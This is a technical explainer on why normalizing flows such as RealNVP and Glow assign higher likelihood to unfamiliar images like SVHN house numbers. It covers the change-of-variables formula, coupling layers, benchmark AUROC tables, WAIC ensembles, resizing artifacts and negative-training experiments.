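# Why normalizing flows assign high likelihood to structured images they were not trained on

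## How a normalizing flow gives an image a likelihood

A normalizing flow is a generative model, a neural network that learns from example images how to produce more like them. It uses an invertible map f to turn each image x into a list of numbers z = f(x), called the latent code, with one entry per pixel value. Running f backwards recovers x exactly. Training adjusts f so that the codes of the training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. To make a new image, one draws Gaussian noise and runs the network in reverse. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* that "flow" refers to the path samples follow through a chain of such maps, and "normalizing" to the direction that takes data to the Gaussian.

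A flow assigns every image an exact likelihood. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) contrasts this with variational autoencoders, another family of generative models, whose training optimizes only a lower bound on the likelihood. Flows trained on one set of images often give equal or higher likelihood to quite different images, especially simpler and smoother ones. This is a problem for using likelihood to detect unfamiliar kinds of input. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) starts by remarking that flows seem ideal for that task. Explaining why the unfamiliar images score so high requires knowing how a flow computes likelihood.

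Most of the experiments use six public image sets, and researchers often shrink the images to a common size so that one flow can score several sets.

| Image set | Contents | Usual size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of objects and animals, such as trucks, dogs and horses | 32 × 32 |
| SVHN | colour photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32 |
| CelebA | colour photographs of celebrities' faces | 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 |
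| ImageNet | about 1.3 million colour photographs in 1,000 classes | 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey | 28 × 28 |
| FashionMNIST | pictures of clothing in grey | 28 × 28 |

A colour image holds three values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose an image is a single number x, the flow doubles it, so z = 2x, and z has the standard Gaussian density. The point x = 0.5 goes to z = 1, where that density is 0.242. An interval of width 0.01 around x = 0.5 goes to an interval of width 0.02 around z = 1, which holds a probability of about 0.242 × 0.02 = 0.00484. The map preserves probability, so the interval around x holds the same 0.00484 in half the width, and the density there is 0.00484 / 0.01 = 0.484. This is the Gaussian density times the stretch, 0.242 × 2. In natural logarithms, the log-likelihood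 of x is −1.419 + 0.693 = −0.726. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) states the same rule in reverse, that probability spread over an interval twice as wide has half the density.

With thousands of numbers, the stretch becomes a ratio of volumes. Close to any given x, f behaves like a linear map, and the matrix of that map, the Jacobian df/dx, holds the derivative of every entry of z with respect to every pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f enlarges a tiny box around x. Putting this factor in place of the 2 gives the change-of-variables formula:

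log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det df/dx|, where z = f(x).

The latent term, log p(z), is the Gaussian log-density of the code. It equals −½ Σᵢ (zᵢ² + log 2π), so it depends only on the squared length of z. It is highest at z = 0, though in thousands of dimensions almost no Gaussian samples fall near that point. The volume term, log |det df/dx|, is high where the flow spreads nearby images far apart. When f is a chain of layers, the volume term is the sum of the layers' log-determinants, because the determinants multiply.

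The result is a density, which can exceed 1 (the map z = 10x gives a density of 3.99 at x = 0). *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that only the integral of a density over a region is a probability. The density at a single image is still usually called its likelihood.

### Training, noise and bits per dimension

Training adjusts the weights of f to raise the average of log p(x) over the training images, a method called maximum likelihood. This amounts to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's density is from the true distribution of the data, because the two quantities differ only in sign and by the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the weights.

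A flow with one weight shows how the two terms oppose each other. Let z = ax with a > 0, and let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average log-likelihood is then log a − ½a²σ², plus a constant. The volume term, log a, increases as the flow stretches the data, while the latent term decreases as codes move away from zero. Setting the derivative 1/a − aσ² to zero gives a = 1/σ, which scales the data to unit variance. Data with σ = 0.1 give a = 10 and a volume term of 2.3, so tightly packed data get a high density. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, interpret the full objective in the same way, with one term favouring codes of small norm and the other keeping the flow from collapsing neighbouring inputs together.

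The formula is for continuous quantities, but the pixel values of digital images are integers from 0 to 255. Consider a model of one pixel that puts a narrow spike on each of the 256 integers and divides its probability equally among them. Spikes of width 0.001 give a density of about 3.9 at the integers, and spikes of width 0.000001 give about 3,900. The likelihood grows without limit while the model captures nothing new about images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the standard solution, dequantization, which adds to every pixel value a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 so that the data fill the gaps between integers. Because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, the mean log-density over the noise is at most log Q(x), where Q(x) is the total probability that the model gives to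 the unit box belonging to the integer image x. Q(x) is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the mean log-density can no longer grow without limit.

The noise gives an image a slightly different code and score with every draw. Uniform noise also spreads the data evenly over small boxes, a distribution that is awkward for a smooth network to fit. *Flow++* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a small second flow to learn the shape of the noise instead. Switching back to uniform noise worsened the likelihood by about 0.127 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. In *Jet*, Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024) warn that low-precision arithmetic can destroy much of the noise's randomness and make likelihoods look better than they are.

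Bits per dimension is the unit in which most of these results appear. It is the negative log-likelihood, converted to bits and divided by the number D of pixel values:

bits per dimension = −log p(x) / (D × log 2),

with natural logarithms and pixels on the 0–255 scale. Lower means more likely. A model that treats all images as equally probable scores 8, the number of bits in a raw pixel value. If pixels have first been rescaled to run from −1 to 1, each integer step shrinks to 1/128 and the score needs a correction of exactly 7 bits. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the figure as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value.

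Dividing by D makes large differences in log-likelihood look small. Glow's 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 correspond to a log-likelihood of about −7,130 nats per image. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension between two CIFAR-sized images is 307 bits in total, so the flow gives one of them a density about 2^307 times that of the other.

### The coupling layer

For a CIFAR-10 image, the Jacobian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, and computing its determinant for every image would be far too slow with an arbitrary network. Coupling layers are designed to avoid this problem. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) introduced the affine version, the building block of the RealNVP flow.

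The layer splits its input in two according to a mask. The visible values pass through unchanged. They also feed a neural network, the st-network, which outputs two numbers for every hidden value: a log-scale s and a shift t. The layer then changes each hidden value x to

y = (x + t) exp(s).

Suppose a hidden pixel has the value 103 and its visible neighbours are 98 and 100. The st-network might output t = −99 and s = −log 4 ≈ −1.39. The layer then outputs (103 − 99) / 4 = 1. Here −t = 99 acts as a prediction of the hidden pixel, and exp(s) = 1/4 scales the prediction error, so an error of four grey levels becomes an output of 1.

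Inverting the layer takes no more work than applying it. The layer leaves the visible values unchanged, so running the same st-network on them gives the same s and t, and x = y exp(−s) − t. In the example this gives 1 × 4 + 99 = 103. Inverting the layer doesn't require inverting the st-network, so the network can be arbitrarily deep and complicated.

The determinant is just as simple. A visible output depends only on its own input, with derivative 1. A hidden output has derivative exp(s) with respect to its own input, and no other hidden value affects it. Listing the visible values first therefore makes the Jacobian triangular, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here ones and the factors exp(s). So

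log |det dy/dx| = sum of s over all hidden values.

The derivatives of s and t with respect to the visible pixels appear only in the block of the Jacobian below the diagonal, so they don't affect the determinant. The pixel in the example contributes −1.39 to the volume term.

Kirichenko et al. and Kolesnikov et al. write the layer in this shift-first order. Dinh et al. scale first, with y = x exp(s) + t. Both forms describe the same family of maps, with t scaled differently, and the sum of s is the same in each.

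The additive coupling layer used in *NICE* (2014), RealNVP's predecessor, drops the scale, so s = 0 and y = x + t. It preserves volume, so its log-determinant is 0 for every image. A flow made of additive layers can also include a fixed rescaling that is the same for all images. Its volume term is still the same for every input, which makes it a constant-volume flow, and only the latent term can make the likelihoods of two images differ.

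### Masks and layout in RealNVP and Glow

One coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so flows stack many of them and swap the roles of the two halves. According to *NICE*, at least three layers are needed for every value to influence every other. The choice of mask determines which values the st-network receives as input.

RealNVP uses two kinds of mask. A checkerboard mask hides every second pixel, like the black squares of a chessboard, so each hidden pixel has visible ones directly beside it. A channel-wise mask hides half of the channels, the stacked layers of numbers (at first red, green and blue) that make up the image. Between the two, a squeeze operation cuts the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and puts the four pixels of each block into separate channels, so a 32 × 32 image with 3 channels becomes a 16 × 16 one with 12. Each new channel is a coarse copy of the picture,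 shifted by a pixel from the next. Kirichenko and colleagues note that, with a channel-wise mask after a squeeze, the st-network therefore still has to predict pixels from their close neighbours.

RealNVP's multi-scale layout repeats this pattern. Each scale except the last applies three checkerboard layers, a squeeze and three channel-wise layers. Half of the values (1,536 of the 3,072 at the first scale in the example) then go straight into the latent code, while the other half continue to the next, coarser scale. The last scale has four checkerboard layers. Passing only half of the values to the next scale saves computation and memory, and the latent code still has as many entries as the image.

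Glow, which Kingma and Dhariwal built, keeps RealNVP's squeeze and multi-scale layout but splits only along channels. In each step, actnorm first rescales and shifts every channel by learned constants. An invertible 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position by multiplying them by a learned matrix W, and an affine coupling layer follows. The log-determinants of actnorm and the convolution depend only on the weights, so any difference in volume term between two images of the same size comes from the values of s in the coupling layers. In RealNVP, the difference can also come from a fixed logit curve applied to the pixels before the first layer, because its stretching counts towards the volume term.

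Most studies of unfamiliar images use RealNVP and Glow, which are no longer the strongest flows. According to Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, interest in flows declined in 2021–22 and revived in 2025, when Zhai and colleagues at Apple presented TarFlow. The table gives each model's bits per dimension on held-out images. Jet's figures were measured after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet.

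| Flow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 32 × 32 | ImageNet 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP (2016) | 3.49 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Glow (2018) | 3.35 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Flow++ (2019) | 3.08 | 3.86 | 3.69 |
| Jet (2024) | 3.02 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| TarFlow (2024) | – | – | 2.99 |

Jet is a stack of affine coupling layers that use Transformers to compute the scale and shift. It has no multi-scale layout, actnorm or 1 × 1 convolution. TarFlow transforms each patch of an image using the patches before it in a fixed order, and reverses that order from one block to the next. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) builds on the same kind of Transformer blocks. All three use the same change-of-variables formula, which has a latent term and a volume term.

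### Scoring images from elsewhere

Images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and images from a different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The simplest likelihood test flags an image as OOD if its log p(x) is below a threshold. The threshold is set so that only a small share of held-out in-distribution images fall below it.

Researchers judge such a test without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random in-distribution image scores above a random OOD image. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, OOD images tend to score higher. At an AUROC of 0.2, the OOD image has the higher likelihood in four out of five such pairs.

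Three further terms describe what might produce such a ranking. A structured image, such as a photograph or a digit, has strongly related neighbouring pixels, unlike random noise. Image complexity is the length of an image after lossless compression, measured in bits per dimension, the same unit as a flow's score. A plain black square compresses to almost 0 bits per dimension, while uniform noise stays near 8. Inductive bias is whatever leads a model and its training to one solution among the many that fit the training data equally well. In a flow, the masks, st-networks and training procedure all contribute to it.

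## Comparing likelihoods across image datasets

Researchers check how a flow scores unfamiliar images by training it on one image set and computing log p(x) for test images from that set and from another. All the images must have the same number of pixel values, because densities over spaces of different dimension are not comparable. The in-distribution test images must be held out from training, because a flow may fit quirks of its training images, which would inflate their scores.

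### Bits per dimension and histograms

Nalisnick and colleagues ran this experiment in 2018 with versions of Glow small enough for a single GPU. The CIFAR-10 model had 24 coupling layers and reached 3.46 bits per dimension on test images, compared with 3.35 for the full-size Glow. They expected the models to assign lower likelihood to the unfamiliar images. The table gives average bits per dimension.

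| Scored images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images of the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Test images of an unfamiliar set | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random inputs | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The house numbers score 1.075 bits per dimension better than the CIFAR-10 test images, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 pixel values. Overfitting does not explain the gap, since CIFAR-10 training and test images differ by only 0.078 bits per dimension.

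A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms of the log-likelihoods. The entire SVHN and MNIST distributions were shifted towards higher likelihood. The same happened with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a related dataset with 100 classes) than to ImageNet. The gap was large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets.

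Single-colour images are the extreme case. The plain grey square gets by far the best score in its column, although no CIFAR-10 photograph is a plain grey square. Random inputs score worst, at 15.773 bits, almost twice the 8 bits of a raw pixel value. A flow doesn't necessarily generate the kinds of pictures to which it assigns high density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that samples from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers.

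Training on the matching dataset still helps. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, 0.332 better than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The corresponding gain for MNIST was 0.571. Both gains are smaller than the likelihood gaps between the image sets, which are 1.075 and 1.125 respectively.

Other generative models show the same reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the 2018 comparison with a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and with a variational autoencoder. After training on FashionMNIST, both models gave higher likelihood to MNIST than to FashionMNIST, and after training on CIFAR-10, both gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Neither model contains coupling layers or uses the change-of-variables formula, so the effect does not require either, although they may still produce it in flows.

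### AUROC for ten pairs of datasets

In 2020 Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP and Glow on five image datasets and computed the AUROC for each dataset against the others of the same type, greyscale or colour. The greyscale datasets included NotMNIST, which consists of letters in many typefaces.

| Trained on | Tested against | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
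| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.721 | 0.802 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.9999 | 1.000 |

Glow's 0.055 in the first row means that a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random SVHN image in only about one pair out of 18. The two flows differ by about 0.03 or less everywhere except on NotMNIST. Other groups found similar results. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained Glow with a different code base and measured 0.075 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In 2026 a continuous flow, which carries an image to noise along a smooth path instead of through a stack of layers, gave 0.105.

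### Which images score higher

Kirichenko and colleagues write that flows learn transformations that "increase likelihood simultaneously for all structured images". If that means that every structured image scores at least as high as the training set, the results in their table contradict it. The unfamiliar images clearly score higher in three of the ten pairs. CIFAR-10 against CelebA is close to chance, and the familiar images score higher in the other six pairs, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 1. The researchers also overstate the pattern in the table's caption, where they write that the unfamiliar set scores higher except when the flow trained on MNIST or SVHN. CelebA against CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST against NotMNIST are also exceptions.

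The data better support a weaker claim, that structured images from other datasets receive far higher likelihoods than noise, whether or not they receive higher likelihoods than the training set. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 2.389 bits per dimension to SVHN and 15.773 to random inputs, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

The effect is also asymmetric. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN the higher likelihood, but a Glow trained on SVHN does not return the favour to CIFAR-10. This looks odd if one thinks of the flow as drawn to whatever is unfamiliar. It makes more sense once the AUROCs are all expressed as the chance that the same set wins:

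| Pair | Chance that the first set's image wins, Glow trained on the first set | Same chance, Glow trained on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN over CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.945 |
| SVHN over CelebA | 0.999 | 0.936 |
| MNIST over FashionMNIST | 0.9996 | 0.867 |
| CelebA over CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.471 |

In the first three rows, the same dataset gets the higher likelihood whichever of the two the flow was trained on. Training on the other dataset narrows the gap but does not reverse it. The choice of training set determines which dataset scores higher only for CelebA and CIFAR-10, whose likelihoods are close.

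Most of the results on colour images therefore fit one order of likelihood. SVHN is highest, CelebA and CIFAR-10 are roughly level below it, and ImageNet is lowest. ImageNet ranks below CIFAR-10 whichever of the two Glow is trained on. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on ImageNet assigned modestly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, and Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.938 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet at 32 × 32.

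The datasets with the highest likelihoods are mostly the simpler ones, in which large parts of each image have one colour. Kirichenko and colleagues mention this about SVHN compared with CIFAR-10, and it is even more obvious in MNIST, where the digits are on a black background. NotMNIST is a partial exception, because its letters look no more complicated to a person than pictures of clothing, yet flows trained on FashionMNIST assign them lower likelihood more often than not.

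The likelihoods of some datasets barely separate. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues tested batches of images, flagging a batch if its average log-likelihood was too far above or below the training average. This test can catch unfamiliar images that score too high. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With a Glow model trained on ImageNet, it flagged only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25, which indicates how much the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 histograms overlap.

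The datasets were even harder to separate when Glow was trained on CelebA. Its likelihood histograms for CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked at nearly the same value, and the average for the CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for CelebA's test images. No threshold on the average, in either direction, could have separated the CIFAR images from the CelebA test images.

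The kind of model also matters. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST produced almost identical likelihood histograms for FashionMNIST and NotMNIST, and the test flagged 1% of NotMNIST pairs. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same images, the test flagged 99%.

### Random seeds, training time and ensembles

Because training starts from random weights, the reversal could in principle be an accident of one run. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues checked this by training five Glows from different starting weights and averaging the likelihoods they gave to each image. SVHN still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, and the histogram looked almost the same as for a single model.

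Stopping training earlier does not help either. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted bits per dimension for SVHN and CIFAR-10 over the course of training, and the flow assigned SVHN higher likelihood throughout. Separate Glow experiments also support this, since their results agree even though Choi and colleagues trained each model for 200,000 steps and Nalisnick and colleagues for 100,000.

Choi and colleagues found a use for several models that does not rely on averaging alone. They scored each image with the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

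WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models.

Models trained from different starting weights should assign similar likelihoods to familiar images and more varied likelihoods to unfamiliar ones, so WAIC's variance term penalizes unfamiliar images. With five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC reached an AUROC of 1.00 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA, compared with 0.075 and 0.756 for a single model. The result surprised Choi and colleagues, who had argued from a Gaussian toy model that WAIC should fail here. They suggested that SVHN's likelihoods are very sensitive to the starting weights and the model's settings.

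Later attempts to reproduce this result mostly failed. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) quote an AUROC of 0.143 for WAIC with Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They took this figure from *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020). The corresponding AUROC for CelebA against SVHN is 0.139. Both scores are about as bad as those from the plain likelihood.

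Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the experiment with five continuous flows. WAIC raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.332, so the SVHN house numbers still usually scored higher. The variance across the five models was no higher for house numbers than for the photographs they had trained on, and its distributions for the two sets overlapped heavily. They suspect that their training method, flow matching, gives more stable likelihoods than Glow's does.

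The formula's units offer another reason for such varied results. SVHN's lead of 1.075 bits per dimension in the 2018 Glow experiment equals about 2,290 nats per image. The variance is in squared nats, so a standard deviation between models of only 48 nats, or 0.022 bits for each of the 3,072 pixel values, produces a penalty of that size. If the models agree closely on CIFAR-10 but differ by that much on SVHN, the penalty cancels the lead. Small differences in how well training converges could therefore turn WAIC from a failure into a success.

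The dispute is about the variance and does not affect the ranking. Each of these studies that reports a single model's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN finds a value close to 0.1 or below.

### Resizing and other sources of error

The images in these datasets often have different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size can create a difference unrelated to their contents. Enlarging an image blurs it because the new pixels are interpolated from old ones, while shrinking does not. If one dataset is enlarged and the other shrunk, a model can distinguish them by blur alone.

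Heng and colleagues measured how large this error can be. Their detector uses a diffusion model, which turns images into noise in many small steps, and computes statistics of the path each image takes instead of its likelihood. The model was trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64, so it needed inputs of that size. When they enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images and shrank the larger CelebA images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999. When they first shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both sets to 64 × 64, so that both were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502, which is about chance.

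The AUROC fell less for other pairs. With CelebA as the in-distribution set, it fell from 0.998 to 0.807 against CIFAR-10 and from 1.00 to 0.981 against SVHN. The average over twelve pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850. Bomatter and colleagues say they shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 in their own comparisons because of the drop from 0.999 to 0.502.

The same mistake should affect flow likelihoods, probably in a predictable direction. Flows tend to give smoother images higher likelihood, so enlarging the unfamiliar set would exaggerate the reversal, and enlarging the training set would hide it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet images gave higher likelihood to SVHN, but this result warrants some caution because SVHN images are usually 32 × 32 and were presumably enlarged for the comparison. Differences in how researchers crop and shrink CelebA may also partly explain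 why Choi and colleagues got 0.756 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA with Glow, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 0.529.

RealNVP complicates the comparison further because it contains batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs using their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. At test time, they normally come from averages stored during training. Song, Song and Ermon (2019) found that if the layer keeps using the current batch at test time, unfamiliar images get much lower likelihoods, while the likelihoods of in-distribution images hardly change. Accidentally leaving the layer in training mode can therefore make the reversal shrink or vanish.

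Resizing cannot explain the two clearest reversals. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have the same original size, as do FashionMNIST and MNIST images, so a flow can score either pair without resizing. Heng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.856 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN under both resizing procedures.

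## What maximum likelihood training leaves undecided

Researchers expected flows to give unfamiliar images low likelihood because a density must integrate to one. If training raises the density around photographs of trucks and dogs, it must lower the density elsewhere, and images of house numbers seem an obvious place. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Bishop, written before flows were developed, for proposing to fit a density to a classifier's training inputs and reject new inputs whose density is too low.

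A flow's probabilities over all possible images must sum to 1, but this constraint is very loose. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scores SVHN images, which are photos of house numbers, at 2.389 bits per dimension. That is 7,339 bits per image, or a probability of about 2^−7,339 for each one. Up to 2^7,339 different images could have that probability before the total exceeded 1. There are 2^24,576 possible images of this size, so the flow must give nearly all of them a lower probability, but nearly all of them look like noise. The constraint therefore doesn't require the flow to give house numbers a lower probability.

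Maximum likelihood training averages log p(x) over the training images alone, so the density elsewhere matters only because the total probability must be one. Theis and colleagues show how weak this constraint is by mixing a good density p for CIFAR-10 images with white noise, so that 99% of samples are noise and 1% come from p. The mixture's density at every image is still at least 0.01 p(x), so the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 0.002 bits per dimension, while Glow's training and test scores differ by 0.078.

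Maximum likelihood also penalizes errors unevenly. Giving a training image a density close to zero greatly lowers the log-likelihood, because the logarithm of the density heads towards minus infinity. Placing probability in empty regions lowers it only by reducing the share left for the data. When Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from several clusters, the maximum likelihood fit covered all the data and much of the empty space.

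### The exact optimum

On a finite training set, the objective has an exact optimum, but this optimum is useless because it assigns zero density to every image outside that set, including the test images. Dequantization turns each training image into a unit box, and the optimal density divides its probability equally among these boxes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each one would need log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, or 0.005 bits per dimension.

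Real flows finish training far from this point. Glow averages 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images, or about 10,400 bits per image. Kirichenko and colleagues also plotted likelihood histograms for RealNVP and Glow on several datasets, and the likelihoods of training and test images had very similar distributions.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a flow's inductive bias, rather than the objective, determines which solution training reaches. The objective neither rewards high density at CIFAR-10 test images nor penalizes it at house numbers. A flow that generalizes to the test images does so because of its architecture and the way it trains, and the same factors may well lead it to assign high density to house numbers too.

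### Proposition 1

Kirichenko and colleagues state the argument formally. Let p be a bounded density on the space of images, D the finite training set, and D_OOD any finite set of other images. Then for every c > 0 there is a density p′ that equals p at each image in D and is at least c at each image in D_OOD. The two densities therefore have the same training likelihood.

The proof moves probability from places where there are no training images:

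1. Draw a ball of radius r around every training image, and let P(r) be the probability that p puts inside these balls. P(r) is at most u times their total volume, so it shrinks to zero as r does. Some radius r₀ therefore makes P(r₀) at most ½.
2. Draw balls around the images in D_OOD, small enough that their total volume is 1/(2c).
3. Let p′ equal p inside the first set of balls. Spread the remaining probability, 1 − P(r₀), evenly over the second set, and let p′ be zero everywhere else.

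The density in the second set is 2c(1 − P(r₀)), the leftover probability divided by the volume. This is at least c because the leftover probability is at least ½.

For example, let p be uniform between 0 and 10, with density 0.1, and let the training points be 2, 5 and 7. Intervals of length 1 around them hold a probability of 0.3, and we leave the density there unchanged. To get a density of at least 5 at the point 9, we spread the remaining probability of 0.7 over an interval of length 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1 around it. The density there is then 7, and the training points still have density 0.1 each.

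The published proof omits the requirement that the two sets of balls not overlap. Smaller balls solve this, since shrinking the second set only raises the density there. The requirement does mean that D_OOD can't contain any training images.

### What the proposition does not show

The density p′ would fail any check on held-out data. In the example, a test point at 3 has density zero, and so does almost every test image in the general construction. Real flows assign high likelihood to test images, so the proposition alone does not explain how they can do this and still assign higher likelihood to house numbers.

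Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, describe a smaller change to the model that barely lowers its test score. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million items, so each has probability 10⁻⁶, and 10,000 other items should have probability zero. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the other items gives each of them 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each genuine item. The average log-likelihood of genuine items falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. When there are fewer other items, a smaller error is enough to give them higher likelihood than the genuine ones. With 100 other items, the model needs to move only 0.01% of its probability, and the average falls by about 0.0001.

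By a rough count, the error in real flows could be smaller still. The Glow trained on SVHN needs 6,319 bits for an SVHN image, so by that model's standard there are roughly 2^6,319 images of house numbers. If the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives each one a probability of 2^−7,339, together they hold about 2^−1,020 of its total probability, which is consistent with its samples never looking like house numbers. Removing that probability would change the CIFAR-10 score far too little to measure.

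The proposition also covers all densities, including ones that no flow can represent. A flow's Gaussian base density is positive everywhere, so the flow cannot have the large regions of zero density that p′ has. A flow might come close to p′, but the proof doesn't establish whether a RealNVP of a given size can, or whether training would find such a flow.

The argument also doesn't favour unfamiliar images, since the same construction can set the density at every SVHN image to zero without changing the training likelihood. It explains why the objective doesn't determine which images get higher likelihood, but not why SVHN images consistently do, across different starting weights and in both RealNVP and Glow. That consistency must come from the models or the images, for example from the way coupling layers predict hidden pixels from their neighbours.

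Finally, the proposition depends on the training set being finite. Theis and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and a model family that contains the true density, maximum likelihood recovers the true density. But a model can be close to the optimum and still rank the wrong items first, as the model in the example of a million items does while within about 0.01 nats of the optimum. Even the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs might not rank house numbers lower, depending on the entropy of the images.

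### Training a flow to push one image set down

If flows simply lacked the ability to tell photographs from house numbers, there would be no need to bring in inductive bias. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with negative training, in which the flow sees both image sets and maximizes

mean of log p(x) over the target images − mean of log p(x) over the OOD images with log p(x) > c.

Without the threshold c, the second term could grow forever as the OOD log-likelihoods fell towards minus infinity. Once an OOD image's log-likelihood drops below c, the image no longer contributes to that term. The researchers set c to −100,000 for colour images, which is about 47 bits per dimension, and to −30,000 for grey ones. They kept the RealNVP architecture and training settings from their ordinary experiments.

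They used three pairs of datasets (CIFAR-10 with CelebA, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and FashionMNIST with MNIST) and trained one flow with each dataset in a pair as the target. Every flow gave the target images high likelihood and the other set very low likelihood, with a clear gap between the histograms. This includes the flows trained to rank CIFAR-10 above SVHN, which ordinary training gets wrong about 94% of the time.

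The effect did not extend to other unfamiliar images. A flow that learned to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one that learned to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN did the same with CelebA. Results on the grey datasets were similar.

Histograms don't say how much target likelihood the flow gave up. Zhang and colleagues measured this with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, in a nearly identical experiment on FashionMNIST and MNIST. They trained five models with each objective:

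| Training | Log-likelihood of FashionMNIST (nats) | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1550 ± 6 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |
| Negative training | −1562 ± 7 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

Completely reversing the ranking lowered the log-likelihood of the clothing images by 12 nats per image, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. The same architecture can therefore fit the clothing images almost equally well whether it ranks the digits above or below them. Ordinary training consistently produces models that assign higher likelihood to the digits.

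Negative training shows that the network can represent the ranking people expected, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to produce it. The maximum likelihood objective is nearly equal for the two rankings and slightly better for the wrong one. The remaining explanation is the path that gradient descent takes through this particular architecture. Negative training can't separate the effects of the architecture and the optimizer, because it changes neither. The 12 nats may not carry over exactly to flows, since PixelCNN++ has no coupling layers.

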